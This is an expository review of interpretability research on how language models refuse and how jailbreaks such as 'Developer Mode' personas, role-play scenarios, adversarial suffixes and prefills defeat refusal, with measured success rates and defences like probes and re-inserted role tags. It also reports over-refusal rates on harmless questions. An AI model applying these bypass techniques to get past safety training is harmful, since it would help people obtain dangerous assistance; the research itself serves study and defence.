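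Kumar and Ahuja examined a jailbreak that tells Llama it is in a "Developer Mode". Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests, and the other weakened one that is active after requests for code. The jailbreak may therefore have weakened the signs of harm while making the prompt resemble a programming task. In an early layer, LOCA needed five changes, and the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. The researchers could not explain why that would help cause a refusal.

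LOCA's main weakness is its reliance on the first token. Some jailbreaks make a model begin with a refusal and then comply. Others make the answer begin with the Roman numeral "I", which matches the first word of "I cannot". In both cases the divergence is small from the start, so LOCA has little to correct. The refused and jailbroken answers had the same first word in 10% of pairs for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma-2.

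Restoring the first token also doesn't guarantee a complete refusal. Kumar and Ahuja used a judge model to assess full answers to 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 changes, and LOCA prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods at every layer tested. This supports LOCA's advantage over those methods, but it doesn't establish that six changes are enough for a full refusal.

### How training shapes the signal

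Developers can train models to refuse in several ways, and the method might affect the internal signal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compared three methods on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the models to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning with reasoning added an explanation before each answer of why the request was safe or harmful. Preference training used pairs of better and worse answers.

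The table shows how often 2,000 adversarial prompts succeeded and how often the models refused XSTest's 250 harmless questions. The over-refusal figures come from a search for refusal phrases, so they are approximate.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Ordinary | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | Preference | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | Ordinary | 44.2% | 36.0% |
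| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| | Preference | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | Ordinary | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| | Preference | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues computed refusal directions by averaging, as Arditi and colleagues had. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and preference training were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. A refusal direction therefore depends partly on the training method, and a finding about one model may not hold for another built on the same base model.

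Researchers used activation patching to identify the circuits behind refusal, the components that affect it and how they work together. In Llama after ordinary fine-tuning, one attention head had the largest effect, making refusal less likely. In Llama after training with reasoning, the largest effect came from an MLP, the computation that follows attention in each layer. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning and preference training spread the effect fairly evenly over the components tested.

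Steering Llama with ordinary fine-tuning towards refusal cut its accuracy on exam questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and to zero at twice the strength, while Gemma's accuracy hardly changed. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering the layers where the refusal direction was largest reduced attack success by 18.8 percentage points, compared with only 5.8 points for the layers where patching had the largest effect. A strong patching effect therefore does not identify the best layers to steer.

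Nguyen and colleagues describe an "alignment trilemma" because no method produced refusals with all three properties they wanted: spread over many components, separate from general ability, and correctable with small edits. They tested three methods on three models of similar size, and results from nine trained models don't show that these goals inherently conflict. Preference training also used a different set of prompts, which makes its results harder to interpret. Some of the circuit results were unstable too. When the researchers resampled the prompts for Gemma after preference training, the rankings of components had a correlation of only 0.39.

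## Recognising harm without refusing

A jailbreak could prevent a refusal either by making the request look harmless to the model or by stopping the model from refusing a request it still recognises as harmful. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), these failures call for opposite remedies. Developers need more or better safety data if the model's representation of harm has degraded, but if it is intact, they need to fix how the model uses it. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can the refusal direction, which may represent harm rather than a decision to refuse.

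### Two positions in the prompt

In a normal prompt, a few role tags separate the user's last word from the start of the answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that removing these tags lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. They suggest that models may not form a refusal signal until they reach the tags. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because a prompt without the tags also differs from the prompts used in chat training.

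It did suggest two positions to compare: the last token of the request and the last token before the answer. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request. At each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by

s = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(answered harmless))

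where cos is cosine similarity and μ is an average hidden state. A positive score means that the hidden state h is closer to the refused harmful requests.

The model's mistakes are the informative cases, because in them it either answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, such as a question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. At the last token of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests scored as harmful even if the model went on to answer them. At the last token before the answer, they grouped by whether the model refused.

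The difference between the averages at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the later position gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

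### A test that reverses the answers

Since both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals can't show that they represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a reply-inversion test. After each request, they added a question about whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. To answer correctly, the model has to use an agreeable word for a harmful request and a word that sounds like a refusal for a harmless one.

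The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests and "Certainly" for harmful ones. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them unchanged. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, because a direction that merely made the model more negative could not have turned "No" into "Certainly".

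The test results are harder to interpret for the refusal direction. "No" was already the correct answer for harmless requests, so an unchanged answer could mean that steering had no effect. Another difficulty is that the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but had to add the refusal direction to every token, including the role tags, because adding it to the request alone did almost nothing. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which suggests that it may control agreeable and disagreeable wording. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) uses the same test to separate attention heads that help a model recognise harm from those that help it refuse.

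Harmfulness directions also vary more by topic than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other topics, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. In the reply-inversion test, subtracting this harmfulness direction from requests on the same topic raised the share of "No" answers to 100%. The share reached only 32% with the direction for political campaigning and 52% with an average over all topics. A single harmfulness direction can therefore miss harm that the model represents in another way.

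### Which jailbreaks leave the harm signal intact

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score to build Latent Guard, a detector that averages s over all layers at the last token of the request and classifies the prompt as harmful if the result is positive. It needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and no separate model. The table shows how often it detected successful jailbreaks, which measures how often the harm signal remained.

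| Kind of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Template, such as role play | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Suffixes nearly always left the signal in place. Persuasive rewriting often removed it, and so did templates in Qwen2, so neither explanation covers every jailbreak even within this study. Persuasion may have had this effect partly because the rewritten request was milder and the model read it correctly. In the researchers' example, a request for a hacking strategy becomes an educational exercise about an imaginary breach and how to prevent it.

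Meta's Llama Guard 3, an external filter, caught at most 17.8% of the successful persuasion prompts. But Latent Guard did badly on text unlike its examples. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version recognised only 20–51% of the unsafe text, depending on the category. After the researchers added a few examples (such as 50) from the category, it recognised 83–95%.

The harm signal also survived fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. The refusal position, where the answer begins, evidently also kept some of the information that distinguishes harmful requests. The researchers computed a direction there from harmless requests and the harmful ones that the models now accepted. Adding this direction to harmless requests still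 produced refusals.

### Following the signal through a role play

Role play is a useful test case because the harmful request stays explicit. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li paired harmful requests with handwritten harmless ones that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both into four role-play settings, such as a military briefing and a historical case study. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without role play, depending on the model and benchmark, and between 0% and 10.4% with it.

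To see what role play changed internally, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones. Call this contrast r without role play and δ with it. Their score is

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along its original direction as before, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. The researchers computed the score over the tokens of the request and again over the role tags that open the answer.

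The score is the length of the new contrast relative to the original, multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two. A score of 0.9 at the request and 0.3 at the start of the answer would mean that role play preserved 90% of the original contrast at the first point but only 30% at the second. The 0.3 could mean that the contrast shrank to 30% of its original length without changing direction, or that it shrank to half its length and turned until its cosine similarity with the original was 0.6.

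The measured gap was even larger. Three models were tested on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. For requests they refused without role play but not with it, their scores, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, were 0.75–0.80 at the request and 0.09–0.14 at the start of the answer. When the models refused despite the role play, the score at the request was about the same, but the score at the start of the answer was 0.26–0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues call the drop between the two positions "safety-relay attenuation".

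The architecture partly determines how the two positions compare, because a model processes tokens in order and instructions after the request can't change the hidden states at the request. The harmful and harmless versions also contain different words, and role play leaves those words in place, so a high score at the request doesn't prove that the model recognises the harm there. The difference between refused and answered requests is better evidence, because both groups were in role play. In some settings, fewer than ten requests still got a refusal, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded these small groups.

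The role-play prompts for Llama and Qwen also lacked the system message used in the other condition. Gemma-2-9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing message can't explain the result in that model.

### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each role play into a persona for the model, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task, rules and format. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 harmful requests. The table gives averages over three models and the four settings. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

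| Parts included | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part of the prompt had much effect alone. If the separate effects of the scenario and the closing instructions added up, the two together would produce harmful answers 31.8% of the time. The actual rate was 65.8%, so the interaction between them accounts for the other 34 percentage points.

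With the persona present, the scenario and closing instructions no longer reinforced each other. The actual rate was 80.2%, slightly below the 83.7% expected from adding their separate effects, perhaps because it had less room to rise.

These interactions depend on the judge model's labels. When the analysis included a fourth model, Qwen3-14B, the judge marked about 16% of the responses as uncertain. If all the uncertain and unclassified responses were relabelled in the least favourable way, the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions could disappear, but adding either part to the other would still increase harmful answers.

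### Reversing the internal changes

Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the hidden states at the role tags that open the answer. Their "repair" adds back r − δ, the part of the contrast that role play had removed. With the best layer and strength, it restored refusal for up to 100% of the requests that had avoided refusal through role play. Removing the original contrast from plain harmful requests prevented up to 96.8% of refusals.

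These are the best results from many settings, and the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they had used to compute them. The repair's effect also depended on the role play. In Qwen3-14B, it raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points for one role play and 0.2 for another.

For a second set of edits, the researchers computed the edits on one set of requests and tested them on another, although most of the test requests had appeared in earlier stages of the project. To undo the effect of one part of a prompt, they shifted the model's hidden states towards their average in prompts without that part. Without a persona, undoing the scenario reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, and undoing the closing instructions reduced them by 11 to 35. The effects were less consistent with a persona. But undoing the scenario also raised refusals of harmless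 requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of the scenario was traced to three attention heads in one layer. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56 points, while doing the same to random groups of heads had no comparable effect. Inserting the three heads' outputs from the scenario prompt into a run without the scenario raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points.

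The edits show that the hidden states where the answer begins can determine whether the model refuses, but not why those states had changed. A strong enough refusal signal there could restore refusal whether role play had hidden the harm from the model or prevented the model from acting on it. A more direct test would restore the harmfulness signal at the request and leave the role tags unchanged. Refusal should return if role play had hidden the harm, but not if it had only prevented the model from acting on it.

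### Evidence that jailbreaks hide the harm

An earlier study favours the other explanation. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 25 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They had ChatGPT turn each harmful request into a harmless one with similar wording, and computed a harmfulness direction from the pairs. Successful jailbreaks substantially reduced the hidden states' similarity to this direction in most of the models. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

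Jailbreaks that reduced the signal more were not clearly more successful. An "evil confidant" persona succeeded 96.9% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B, though it reduced the signal relatively little. Two jailbreaks that mix the harmful request with harmless writing tasks tended to reduce the signal most, but they were not the most successful. Most of the text in those prompts is harmless, so a low reading may be partly accurate. Ball and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest that hiding harm may not be the only way for a jailbreak to succeed.

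They also found that different kinds of jailbreak have partly the same effect on a model's hidden states. For each kind, they averaged the change it caused and subtracted this average while the model processed other successful jailbreaks. On average, fewer than 14% of those jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57–71% after subtracting a random vector. The shared effect could be a loss of harm recognition, but a loss of the refusal signal would produce the same result.

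### Position, attack or model

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers measured. Ball and colleagues measured at the tag that ends the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. A successful jailbreak should lower a reading there simply because the model is not about to refuse.

Ball and colleagues anticipated this problem and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B, but the conclusion was similar. The measured position therefore explains much of the difference, though probably not all of it. The same doubt applies to He and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks deceive models by moving the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of safe ones, because their probes may also have detected the upcoming answer rather than harm.

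Which signals an attack lowers depends on the type of attack, even when they are measured at the same token positions. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token before the answer, as Zhao and colleagues had. In Llama-3.1-8B, a persona jailbreak left the harmfulness signal high and suppressed the refusal signal, which agrees with the role-play results. Requests that another model had repeatedly rewritten produced a low harmfulness signal and an active refusal signal. Requests disguised as code lowered both signals to nearly the level of harmless prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B showed similar patterns.

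The rewritten requests complicate both explanations. They succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so a high reading on the refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal. Rewriting may also have made the requests milder, as with persuasion.

Differences between models are harder to rule out, because the studies used different ones. Templates did not usually hide the harm signal from Latent Guard in either Llama model, but they did so about half the time in Qwen2. MPT 7B was the exception in Ball and colleagues' results. Even models with the same training can differ. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three base models with 1 billion parameters on each of 25 datasets, gave all 75 models the same safety training, and measured how often each failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

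Two copies of one base model, trained on the safety examples in different orders, had failure rates that correlated at 0.984 across the prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same data, only slightly above the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. Chance differences in pretraining therefore affect which jailbreaks work. These correlations only measure the behaviour of small models, but they are a reason not to assume that an internal mechanism found in one model exists in another.

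Differences in position and attack together explain most of the conflict. Suffixes and personas often weaken refusal but leave a readable harm signal, while rewriting or disguising a request more often weakens the harm signal itself. The two explanations that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 may each be correct for different jailbreaks.

### What "the model knows" can mean

Zhao and colleagues give evidence that a model's hidden states contain information that separates many harmful requests from harmless ones, and that changing this information changes the model's answer to a direct question about harm. They call their score the model's "belief" about harm, but their evidence does not establish that a jailbroken model knows the request is harmful and answers anyway.

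However, they ran the reply-inversion test on plain requests. For jailbreaks, they measured only the score, so they did not show that a jailbroken model would call the request harmful if asked. Asking would also change the prompt, and might restore a judgement that played no part in the original answer.

Probe results may not show whether a model recognises harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that harm probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training examples, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. It concludes that the probes learned superficial patterns. Jailbreaks are deliberately unusual prompts, so probe scores on them may be just as unreliable.

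Some probes detect more than alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies prefills, which come after the prompt and so can't alter its harm reading. Its probe separated harmful from harmless questions in XSTest, where the two share words, with an AUROC of 0.79. But the probe's average score for the harmful questions was only 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't indicate confident knowledge that they were harmful.

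"Knows" also suggests a yes-or-no state, while the measured signals vary in strength. Aziz and colleagues found a weaker harm signal in rare languages and had to strengthen it to get refusals. A jailbreak could weaken the signal enough that it no longer triggers a refusal, while a probe with a lower threshold still classifies the request as harmful. An experimenter might then conclude that the jailbreak had broken the link between recognition and refusal, even though the link still worked and the signal was just too weak.

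## How the model's own first words and reasoning affect refusal

Most jailbreaks change the prompt, so they can alter how a model interprets a request as well as how it responds. A prefill leaves the prompt unchanged and supplies only the first words of the answer. Because the prefill comes after the request, it can't work by hiding the harm in the hidden states at the request's tokens.

### Why an answer depends on its opening

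Because a model generates its answer one token at a time, the probability that it gives the answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each token in a model's answer depends on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Nothing in the sequence shows whether the model generated those earlier tokens or someone else supplied them.

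Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with words of agreement 1% of the time. After agreeing, it gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. An attacker who simply asks will get a harmful answer in 0.9% of attempts, but one who supplies the agreement as a prefill will get one in 90%. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, but the prefill makes it continue from an opening it would rarely have written, and safety training may have taught it little about what to do after such an opening.

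### Safety training that changes only the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that most safety training produces shallow alignment, which changes a base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer.

Chat models open their refusals in very few ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test whether such an opening is enough to make an answer safe, researchers took base models, which had no safety training, and prefilled the start of their answers with the words of a refusal. Without a prefill, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the prefill "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned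 from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so a model could do well on standard safety tests even if safety training had taught it only the opening.

To find out whether it had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models token by token. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to the same requests. At each position k, they gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and measured how differently the models predicted the next token:

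D(k) = Σ p_chat(t) · log[p_chat(t) / p_base(t)]

The sum is over every token t in the vocabulary, and D is the KL divergence, which LOCA also uses. With only two possible tokens, the divergence would be about 2.65 if the chat model gave them probabilities of 95% and 5% and the base model gave them 5% and 95%. It would be about 0.005 if the chat model gave them 60% and 40% and the base model gave them 55% and 45%.

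In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted the next words much as the base models did. When the researchers prefilled the chat models with more and more tokens of the harmful answers, the rate of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that begins by helping with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

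Qi and colleagues use the same idea to explain other weaknesses. Adversarial suffixes are usually optimised to make an agreeable opening more likely. Sampling many answers at a high temperature will eventually produce an opening that isn't a refusal. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

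The prefill results are better evidence for shallow alignment than the token-by-token comparison. In most texts, later tokens are more constrained by what precedes them, so two models may agree more about them even when the text is harmless. Repeating the comparison with harmless answers would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety. The account of suffixes is also incomplete, because Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found that a suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening.

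### What a prefill changes inside the model

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon looked for where inside the model a prefill prevents refusal. The prefill was a three-word phrase of agreement. The table shows how often six chat models refused harmful requests with and without it.

| Model | No prefill | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
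| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% |

A probe for harm, applied to the last token of the prompt, gave an average score of 0.975 to the requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered because of the prefill. The average was 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without a prefill and 0.055 for harmless ones. The prefill comes after that token, so it could not have lowered these scores. But the scores show that the model complied with requests it had represented as strongly harmful, so a weak harm signal doesn't explain why it complied.

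With a milder prefill, the harm signal still had some influence. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The probe's score predicted which requests it would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words barely predicted refusal.

Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction to the hidden states of the answer, over a window containing the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it to the whole window made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse 41% of the requests, and adding it to the first half alone made it refuse 42%. Adding it to the second half alone restored refusal for only 6% of requests, even at twice the strength. Adding it to a single token at the start of the answer restored refusal for 9%.

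Refusal therefore depends on more than one early token. The paper's title overstates how special the first half of the window is, since the first third worked about as well. When Kwon skipped the prefill and changed only the tokens the model had generated, at most 3% of refusals returned, so the hidden states of the prefill were essential. Random directions restored 14% of refusals on average in a setting where the harm direction restored 48%, so part of the effect came from simply disturbing the model.

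A different edit worked better. Kwon took the average hidden state from answers in which the model was refusing, subtracted the average from answers in which it was complying after the prefill, and added the difference to the early part of new prefilled answers. This restored 74% of refusals, while a random vector of the same size restored none. But the hidden states from the refusing answers belonged to the words of a refusal, so the edit may work largely by putting the model in the state of having already begun to refuse. The model would then still be depending on its early words, but they would favor refusal instead of compliance.

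### Ordinary text continuation

A prefill might work by suppressing the trained safeguard, or it might only make compliance the natural continuation of the text. To separate these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the prefill. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, or blocking attention to the prefill later in the answer, had almost no effect.

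Kwon ran the same test on the base version of the model, which has no trained safeguard for the prefill to suppress. Blocking attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, blocking cut it from 68% to 30%, against 66% for the control. The earlier result is what one would expect if the prefill had been suppressing a safeguard, but a model without one relies on the prefill in much the same way, so the prefill seems to sustain compliance mainly through ordinary text continuation.

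The wording of the prefill also matters, as this explanation predicts. When Kwon started the model's response with an agreement to write a poem, the model almost never refused, but it continued with the poem and gave no harmful instructions.

Safety training did have an effect. When blocking attention made the compliant continuation less likely, about eight times as much of the freed probability went to refusal words in the chat model as in the base model. Kwon could not fully determine whether this comes from a safeguard that the prefill had been suppressing or from a tendency to refuse when the text has no clear direction. The base-model control shows that text continuation alone can produce the dependence on the prefill, but it can't rule out some suppression in the chat model as well.

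Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the prefill was less effective to begin with, and blocking attention to it did not clearly restore refusals. Kwon also counted refusals by searching for fixed phrases. This seems to have had little effect on the main result. In a sample of 50 prefilled answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 were not refusals, and 45 of those contained harmful content. The method matters more for the attempts to restore refusal, where many of the answers without a refusal phrase were evasive rather than harmful, so the 42% may understate how much safer the answers became.

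### Parts of the model that favour continuing or refusing

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* examines the same conflict in individual attention heads. When Deng, Yang and colleagues ended the user's message with a phrase inviting the model to continue, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B usually refused harmful requests. When they moved the phrase past the tag that closes the message, making it a prefill, the attack success rate rose substantially. The wording was the same, so the increase must have come from the phrase's position.

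The researchers used patching to find the heads that contributed most to the difference, then set each head's output to zero. They called a head a safety head if attacks succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often. Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads in Llama-2 by five reduced attack success on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%. Doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

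This test doesn't fully justify the heads' names. It shows that the heads push in opposite directions during this attack, but a continuation head might specifically promote compliance rather than the continuation of text in general. Measuring the effect of the same heads on harmless passages would distinguish the two. The safety heads also had different effects in the two models. In a version of the reply-inversion test from the previous section, removing them from Llama-2 cut the share of harmful requests it recognised as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%. Removing them from Qwen did not change the result, which suggests that they affect refusal there but not recognition.

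Deng and colleagues also used this competition to build a defence. They ran each model once with its safety heads amplified and once with its continuation heads amplified, then used the difference between the two sets of predictions to adjust the choice of each token. On JailbreakBench, attack success fell from 26% to 11% in Llama-2 and from 36% to 9% in Qwen. With randomly chosen heads, it fell only to 24% and 30%, so the selected heads influence this attack more than random ones do.

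All of these success rates come from answers of at most 32 tokens, which is only long enough to show how an answer begins. A model that started to comply but refused a sentence later would count as jailbroken, and one that began cautiously but then gave instructions might count as safe.

Kwon found that removing any single head from Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusal of plain requests intact. This seems to contradict the earlier result about individual heads, but the two may be compatible. On a plain request, many parts of the model contribute to refusal, and removing one makes no difference. After a prefill, the tendencies to continue and to refuse may be nearly balanced, so a few heads can determine the outcome.

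Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the harmful opening itself. The prompt hid a dangerous word in the initial letters of other words, and the researchers traced which internal features were active as the model responded. The model assembled the word letter by letter without first representing what it meant, so there was little to trigger a refusal until the word was part of the answer. By then the model had begun to explain, and features that favour grammatical and consistent text led it to finish the sentence before refusing at the start of the next one.

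Haiku did not recognise the harm in the prompt, whereas Kwon's models represented it strongly from the beginning. In both cases, the words already in the answer led the model to continue answering. Haiku later refused after it had started to comply, which is a counterexample to the strictest version of shallow alignment. However, the study examines a single prompt in detail, so it provides little evidence of how often models recover in this way.

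### Prefills on recent open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can write the beginning of its answers. They can also leave out any external filter, so the safeguards trained into the model are the only protection. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested 50 models from six developers, using 23 kinds of prefill with five versions of each. The 179 requests were plainly harmful, and many concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as successful only if both judge models rated the answer as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose.

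For nearly every model, almost every request got a harmful answer with at least one of the 115 prefills. The most resistant of the large recent models, Qwen3-Next Thinking, still gave a harmful answer to 75% of them. With so many attempts, some successes could be luck or errors by the judges, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. Most of the large recent models resisted these attempts much better. But an updated DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests at least once, so the prefills had less effect on that model than its success rate with them would suggest. Larger models in the same family were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

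Simple agreement was among the least effective kinds of prefill. Averaged over six large recent models, it worked on 19.6% of requests, compared with 47.1% for agreement that named the harmful task and 73.7% for text that imitated a system message. A similar simple phrase worked almost every time on the small models in Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. Newer models may have learned to recover from a bare agreement, but the two studies also counted different things, as Kwon mainly measured the absence of a refusal.

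Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the nonprofit FAR.AI, report a starker result for a newer open-weight model in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a prefill, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The researchers used the same short prefill every time, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of many prefills for each request. The low rate for direct requests shows that the developer had trained the model to refuse them, but that training evidently did not carry over to an answer that had already begun.

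### Making the model start its answer again

Qi and colleagues proposed training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. They found that this often makes a model more robust to prefills, suffixes and random sampling. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, used much longer prefills to test how far into an answer this protection lasts. They took harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens, prefilled models with the first part of each, and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal.

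A 25-token prefill reduced refusals by ordinary chat models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 held up better against shorter prefills, but its refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. Deeper training helped but did not solve the problem. With 500 tokens of harmful text prefilled on AdvBench requests, an ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the time, while a version with deeper training refused 58.1% of the time. After 50 steps of further fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the refusal rate of the version with deeper training dropped from 90% to 10% with a 100-token prefill.

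Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no training. At regular intervals, the software copies the unfinished answer and adds the role tags that normally open the assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the answer continue. In the Gemma test, this raised the refusal rate from 0.4% to 90.8%. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate to over 95%, even with a 500-token prefill.

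This is good evidence that refusal is tied to a position in the sequence. With the same harmful text in its context, the same model will continue the text if it is mid-answer but refuse if the tags suggest that a new answer is about to begin. This also fits Zhao, Huang and colleagues' finding that models refuse less when those tags are removed from a prompt.

In a second version, a probe reads the hidden states at the inserted tags, so the model doesn't have to write anything. It caught 99.7% to 100% of the 500-token prefills on Gemma, depending on the set of requests, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. A probe at the last word of the unfinished answer was less accurate. By the time the probe reads the tags, the context contains hundreds of tokens of openly harmful text, so the near-perfect scores don't mean that the model had recognised every request as harmful from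 the start. For jailbreak prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden states of harmful and harmless cases overlapped before the answer began and became easier to separate as it grew.

Both versions depend on software that the operator controls. A company that serves a model from its own computers could use them, but someone running Kimi K3.1 Pro at home could leave them out as easily as they could write the prefill.

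### When reasoning weakens refusal

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer, so it can affect refusal as the opening words do. It might help by letting the model check whether a request is harmful, or it might supply a justification for answering it.

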